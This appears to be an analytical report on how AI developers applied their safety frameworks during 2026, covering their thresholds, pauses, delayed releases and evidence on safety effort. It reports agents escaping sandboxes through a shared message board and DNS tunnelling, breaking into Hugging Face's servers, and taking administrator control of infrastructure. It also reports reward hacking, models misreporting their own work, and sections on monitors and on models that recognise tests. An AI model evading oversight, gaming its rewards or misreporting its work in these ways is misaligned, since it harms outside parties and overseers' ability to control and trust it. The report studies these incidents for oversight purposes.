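| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework. xAI had one, but it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds did not really bind it. The reviewers found that even the better frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They wrote that the shifting standards had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

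The grades call for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that they rest mostly on public documents and that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A company that describes its precautions well may therefore get a better grade than one that takes precautions without publicising them. Several of the reviewers, like the institute itself, are also known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own controls.

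The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic's July revision.

These limits matter less for the finding about pledges, because pledges are public and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. The limits matter a great deal for judging whether a company follows its framework, which readers often can't tell from public documents.

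### A test case: Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the best available test, because outsiders with unusual access checked the company's judgement. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve AI doing the research.

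For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would see without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling here means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so the effective scale of training becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. Two years of such progress in one year would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as large. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the work does not always bring twice the progress.

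On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It did not think Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

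METR (2026) then reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it.

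In its next report, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. The public statement was true, but its readers would hardly guess how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

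In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

By October the case was stronger. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold already looked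 crossed.

With a range that wide, no measurement could settle whether the true figure was just below or just above 2. That required a judgement, which the policy assigned to Anthropic.

On 26 October the company warned investors, in its filing for a public share sale, that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

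To raise protection in time, a developer has to act on forecasts, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

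### What the declaration required

Anthropic's policy lists five commitments for a company past this threshold. Anthropic must complete ambitious research projects on securing its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It must keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must systematically examine Claude's tendencies, partly by studying what happens inside the model. Its own testers must become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. It must report on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

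According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its jailbreak-finding goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

None of the five undertakings requires Anthropic to slow down. The more demanding measures are in the recommendations for the industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers and controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Several of the five undertakings overlap with the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

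It is unclear whether the declaration activated the conditional promises to delay, which apply to a "highly capable" model. The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. A company can therefore meet the threshold without having a model that does. Even if one of its unreleased models qualified, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could contain the risk and it did not yet match them.

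### Do the thresholds bind when they are expensive?

Thresholds have changed developers' behavior when the required protection was affordable. Anthropic built its weapons classifiers to comply with its policy. The company says it met that standard alone and at reasonable cost, but may not be able to do so at higher levels.

At those levels, developers have mostly rewritten the rule before it could stop them. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause while it was having difficulty ruling out that its models had reached its research threshold. It gave this as a reason in its announcement, explaining that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Before any of its models had reached the High threshold, OpenAI gave itself a way to lower its requirements. Both companies changed their rules in public, through the procedures they had written for changing them, so a compliance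 audit would not have caught the problem.

The softer rule has the advantage of giving developers less reason to deny that they have crossed a threshold. If crossing it means stopping work, the people who decide whether a company has crossed it have a strong incentive to find that it has not, and with an estimate anywhere between 1.3 and 3, they could say so honestly. Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the research threshold met because the declaration required so little. In a voluntary framework, there may therefore be a trade-off between how much a threshold requires of developers and how willing they are to admit crossing it.

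Outside enforcement could ease that choice. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold before making any separate public announcement that Zinner could find. Companies risk lawsuits for misleading investors, but mostly criticism for being slow to apply their own safety policies. The order may have been a coincidence, since McCandlish had already promised a fuller report. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses those laws in separate documents and keeps its main policy voluntary.

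Anthropic also told investors that it was considering another revision. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it may change the policy to keep people in control of that work. This rule would be stricter than the current one, and keeping it would probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage if a rival let its own models work unsupervised.

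## Did developers hold back models they judged dangerous in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or delayed valuable work, citing safety. These decisions are better evidence of safety effort than a written policy, because a company that delays its best model loses sales and part of its lead. Most of the decisions also have a date and a stated trigger, so readers can check whether the developer acted on a warning or only after something had gone wrong.

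### Anthropic keeps Mythos off the market

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's system card. The company announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, invited partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could use it for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

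Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because it wanted to give the industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction seemed justified.

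Anthropic's decision to hold back its model is the clearest case of a developer giving up sales before its model had hurt anyone. Anthropic based the decision on what the model could do in tests. No written rule required it to hold the model back, since its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with heavy filters on biology and hacking. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That period of 15 weeks slightly overstates the delay, because Anthropic would have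 spent part of it testing any new model. Counting from the April announcement, the delay was nine weeks, still a long time when rivals are only months apart.

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials had learned of their report. The government lifted the order some weeks later, after working with Anthropic to analyse the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

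Anthropic did not choose this suspension, so it is not evidence of the company's caution. But it raised the private stakes for every developer, because a jailbreak could now take a company's best product off the market for weeks, whereas previously it had led to bad headlines.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of their tasks ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access and no permitted way for agents to contact each other. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents began leaving messages there in files for other agents to read. They also exploited a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. The first message dates from 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road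 ahead* (2026).

One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with the later trouble did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity took Artifactory down. The security team fixed one known vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had the board and internet access again.

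The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, asks a model to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up and looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next few days agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

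Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It quarantined the main model, delayed training runs and moved staff to security and alignment.

OpenAI already had precautions that would probably have prevented much of this. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and control software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, so its effort matched the stakes as it saw them, but it misjudged where the danger was, as it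 had with GPT-4o's flattery.

Anthropic's hacking tests went wrong too, and between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but it concluded that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents did not stop Anthropic from releasing its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

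### OpenAI slows down, then launches Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before from a few days of test results and expert opinion, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, before its tests could confirm the danger. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was also following its safety framework, which requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

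A broader slowdown became public on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. During the pause it attacked its own research systems, repaired them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller ones continued. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons, and reported that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

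OpenAI quantified only one of these costs, monitoring. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

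This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, not training it, so the figure is not a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. If the company spent $100 million running agents that it had to monitor, the monitoring would cost about another $20 million. An extra 20% is high for an AI safeguard. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers probably add less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model.

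OpenAI began releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then it had rated the model Critical outright. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the general version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, and vetted security professionals get more freedom. Altman told reporters that officials had reviewed Astra under a voluntary White House process and asked for no changes to its safety measures. OpenAI also acknowledged that an experimental version had taken administrator-level control of parts of the company's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

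At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "safety has to become our top priority" (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI responded to the highest danger rating it had given any model by partially slowing down and making its security much better, but it still released the product to paying customers within about a month.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

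On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task that required it to find information about the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent looked for a way to reach the internet and found one in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It consulted a public chatbot by hiding questions in DNS requests. After a test question returned the answer that the capital of France is Paris, it sent 18 more.

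The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after one of them acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that news of the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer.

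During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

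In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. Counting back from 1 October, the pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the run in which the agent had escaped. It decided on the wider pause later. If that began when the news came out on 25 September, most of the affected work stopped for about six days. However, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

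On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, said the new version was less lazy than its predecessor but more often misrepresented what it had done and used outside tools without asking permission. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training.

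The announcement came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its annual conference for software developers was the next day, and Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation and two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. In simulated workplace tasks, the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The delay therefore led to an improvement in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had done badly, but some of the dishonesty remained.

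### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic told investors in its 26 October filing for a public share sale that it had recently delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. It wanted better protection against theft of the finished weights.

On 30 November, Amodei said that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the security and alignment work was not good enough by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help with research on future models, with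 an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

No public rule required the delay. Anthropic had already decided on it when it declared that it had met its research threshold, and that declaration did not oblige it to slow down.

### Did developers respond to the stakes or to incidents?

The main decisions compare as follows:

| Decision | How long | Anticipatory or reactive | Required by a framework? |
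|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | Nine weeks until a public version | Anticipatory | No |
| OpenAI pauses training of its newest models (summer) | Two weeks | Mostly reactive | Not clearly |
| OpenAI pauses less secure work on Astra (August) | Varied, with launch after 27 days | Anticipatory | Yes |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run (August) | Still on hold on 26 August | Both | Not clearly |
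| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | 6 to 11 days | Reactive | Arguably |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | Anticipatory | Not clearly |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (disclosed in October) | At least six weeks | Anticipatory, by its own account | No |

OpenAI's framework arguably required the September pause, because it requires adequate safeguards for Critical models during development. OpenAI admitted that the escape had disproved an assumption in its safety case, the written argument that its safeguards were adequate.

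Four of the seven decisions came before the harm they were meant to prevent, which is better than a sceptic would have expected given the record of early chatbots. But only the Mythos decision came before the Hugging Face break-in. After July, developers that seemed to be anticipating harm were also reacting to that incident. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra for unauthorised behaviour with new methods based on the break-in, so even a decision that followed from test results could have been influenced by it.

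The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's responses in May and July. In late May, a team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI carried on. In July, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after much the same behaviour harmed an outside party. The models' abilities had probably not changed much in those seven weeks, but the consequences had become visible. This counts against the claim that developers increase their safety effort in anticipation of higher stakes.

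A more charitable explanation is that the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run. But a developer that misses its own warnings will respond only to incidents, whatever its intentions. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi wrote that many people grew far more alarmed as they learned about the state of supervision at the frontier.

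The size of each response also did not follow the measured danger very closely. Astra reached the highest threshold for hacking and went on sale within a month, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, an update to the same model, because it was less honest and overstepped its instructions. This can make sense, because OpenAI could put filters around Astra's hacking skills but had no comparable filter for a model that misreports its own work, so it had to train the model further. How long a developer holds a model back seems to depend on whether the developer has a remedy ready as well as on how much harm the model could do.

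### What the delays cost, and what else might explain them

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing. Both companies needed investors to believe that they would stay ahead.

Their rivals continued developing and releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its executives said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. In August, the payments news site PYMNTS headlined its report on the training pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

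Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over Chinese models. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimated, six weeks brings as much progress as 12 weeks did then. These comparisons somewhat overstate the loss, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and planning the next one while it delays pretraining.

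Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, is unimpressed by the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The delay was presented in October as a risk to investors and in November, after the listing, as an example of leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out ten days before the listing. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay.

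The share price is weak evidence that the delay was free publicity, since index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the filing, Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Still, the criticism about verification is right. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, because they could not buy it, but they have to take the company's word for the date of a training run.

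Publicity explains OpenAI's decisions less well, because a company seems to gain little by telling customers, just before its own conference, that its next model is less honest than the last.

Technical trouble better explains some of them. Aamir Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was discussing a slowdown while so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, since it can use some of its chips to serve customers. But the first training pause came before Astra's launch caused the shortage, and if OpenAI had simply wanted to save computing power, it would not have added new monitoring that used so much of it and made the shortage worse.

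GPT-6.1's safety problem was also its technical problem. A coding assistant that hides what it has done and uses tools without permission is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hold it back even if it could not hurt anyone outside the company. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will miss a launch date over a model's behaviour, but poor evidence that it would do so for a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who didn't use it.

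Fear of regulation probably mattered as well. After the break-in, members of Congress promoted an AI Kill Switch Act, and *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, connects the bill with the new security measures. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Developers that feared the White House most would have had little reason to slow down in September, although Anthropic had learned in June that the government could take its models off the market overnight.

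None of these motives shows that the effort was fake, since OpenAI did repair its systems and Anthropic did lose months of sales. But the motives do suggest that much of the effort followed private stakes, such as lawsuits, new laws and unreliable products, which rose sharply in 2026 along with the public stakes. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is the hardest to explain by private stakes, because in April no regulator was demanding it and the model worked very well. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

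### Acting alone and acting together

The leaders of both companies said that what they could do alone was limited. In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other developers, but that some developers might not agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that companies should coordinate to slow down as needed, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow the pace of development.

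Amodei also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. In the second part, published on 30 November, he proposed laws to bring this about. They would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same sort of access as employees. They would also block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He still rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

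Critics see self-interest in such proposals. David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let established developers shut others out, and that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Albergotti and the critics could both be right, since a rule can protect both the public and an established company.

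A proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, allows a rough estimate of how much competition shortens the time a developer is willing to wait. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor, to give people time to study it, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's current waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment, is 14 days. He therefore thinks the right delay, if every developer has to observe it, is about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone.

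## If effort does rise, does control rise with it?

A longer wait between models makes the models safer only if researchers know how to use the time. The rebuttal's fourth premise is that they do, or soon will, and that extra effort will therefore bring enough control.

For some safety problems, it is reasonable to expect more effort to bring more control. A developer that wants to keep a test model off the internet can check the network settings, add a second barrier and pay someone to watch for escapes. To block questions about nerve agents, it can train a filter. Engineers rarely do these jobs perfectly, but they know how to do them better. The UK AI Security Institute needed hours instead of minutes to get past biological safeguards after developers added more layers.

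For other problems, nobody knows what extra effort should go into. The most important is verifying how a model will behave in real use if it can tell when it is being tested. Critics complained in 2022 that developers had no better technique ready for stronger models, and developers still have no reliable one for this problem.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If such a model would recognise 99% of the tests and misbehave in the rest, a clean result would be almost impossible, so the developer can nearly rule this possibility out. If the model would recognise 99.9% of them, it would still have a 37% chance of a clean result, and the developer's estimate should fall only to about 4%. If it would recognise every test, the estimate should stay at 10%, even after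 a million tests. More spending helps only if it produces tests that the model doesn't recognise, and this gets harder as models get better at recognising them.

### What effort has bought

Anthropic's response to its hacking incidents shows that some problems respond well to spending. The company had largely relied on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment, so one mistake was enough to connect its models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the barriers it then added. A classifier now looks for attempts to escape, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to have each model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real evaluation begins.

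In April, Anthropic began a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it paused most new product features. The teams cut the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. However, Anthropic admits that this work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the incidents it reported in July took place.

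Better training also seems to improve control. Anthropic found that its models misbehaved less on unfamiliar tests when researchers improved the quality and variety of the training examples. Teaching a model both the principles behind good behaviour and examples of it appeared to work best. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

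### Cheating rates as evidence of effort

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in early December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task as instructed. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. The best results appear in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and the worst in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, while the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's tracker:

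| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, Neon, so a high rate is evidently avoidable with current technology. The gap suggests that Google worked harder to prevent cheating in Neon.

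Gray Swan's results don't prove that more effort brings more control, because it measured behaviour and not spending. Neon is from a newer generation than 3.8 Flash, so Google may have used a better method that it didn't have when it trained the older model. Flash models are also Google's faster, cheaper line, though size and ability may matter less than expected, since CyberScoop reports that the UK institute found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat. The institute's researchers blamed training and alignment techniques, but a developer can choose a good technique by luck or work hard with a bad one.

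Google also did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. A single measure of effort for each company would miss such differences. Google may have concentrated more on attacks by outsiders, which business customers worry about, than on whether Flash did its tasks honestly.

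Other results make OpenAI's lead look less secure. In July the UK institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the cheating rates in the institute's hacking tests were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be chance, so three successive OpenAI models showed no clear progress. The two organisations used different tests, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop to 0.8% is real improvement. If most of it is, OpenAI made the improvement after the Hugging Face break-in showed what cheating could lead to.

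Even a rate of 0.8% is high enough to matter. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a company ran 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had running at once, and each met ten opportunities a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 2,400 instances of cheating a day. Most would be trivial, but the number wouldn't fall if the company cut the rate to a tenth and then ran ten times as many agents.

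### Anthropic's flawed training environments

Models mostly learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. A developer builds thousands of environments, each with a task and a way to score the result. If the scoring has a loophole, the model earns a reward for finding it, and further training strengthens the habit that led to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, which OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, also thought OpenAI's agents had been pursuing a score rather than a longer-term scheme.

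In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

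This was a real sacrifice, and it solved the immediate problem because staff noticed in time. By spring, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and new flaws appeared faster than people could fix them.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings, and let them back in only after repairs. The company concedes that flawed environments still get through. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

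The company also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring what this effort achieves. It trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be flawed, then put the model into simulated versions of the summer's hacking incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

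Anthropic concludes that its quality control is a major reason its products do not act like this. The comparison supports that conclusion, although it exaggerates the contrast, since no developer would knowingly train a product only on flawed environments. It is much better evidence that neglecting quality control is dangerous than that careful quality control is enough. Mythos 5 took reckless actions on the real internet despite the spring overhaul, and Anthropic suspects that flaws it had missed were partly responsible.

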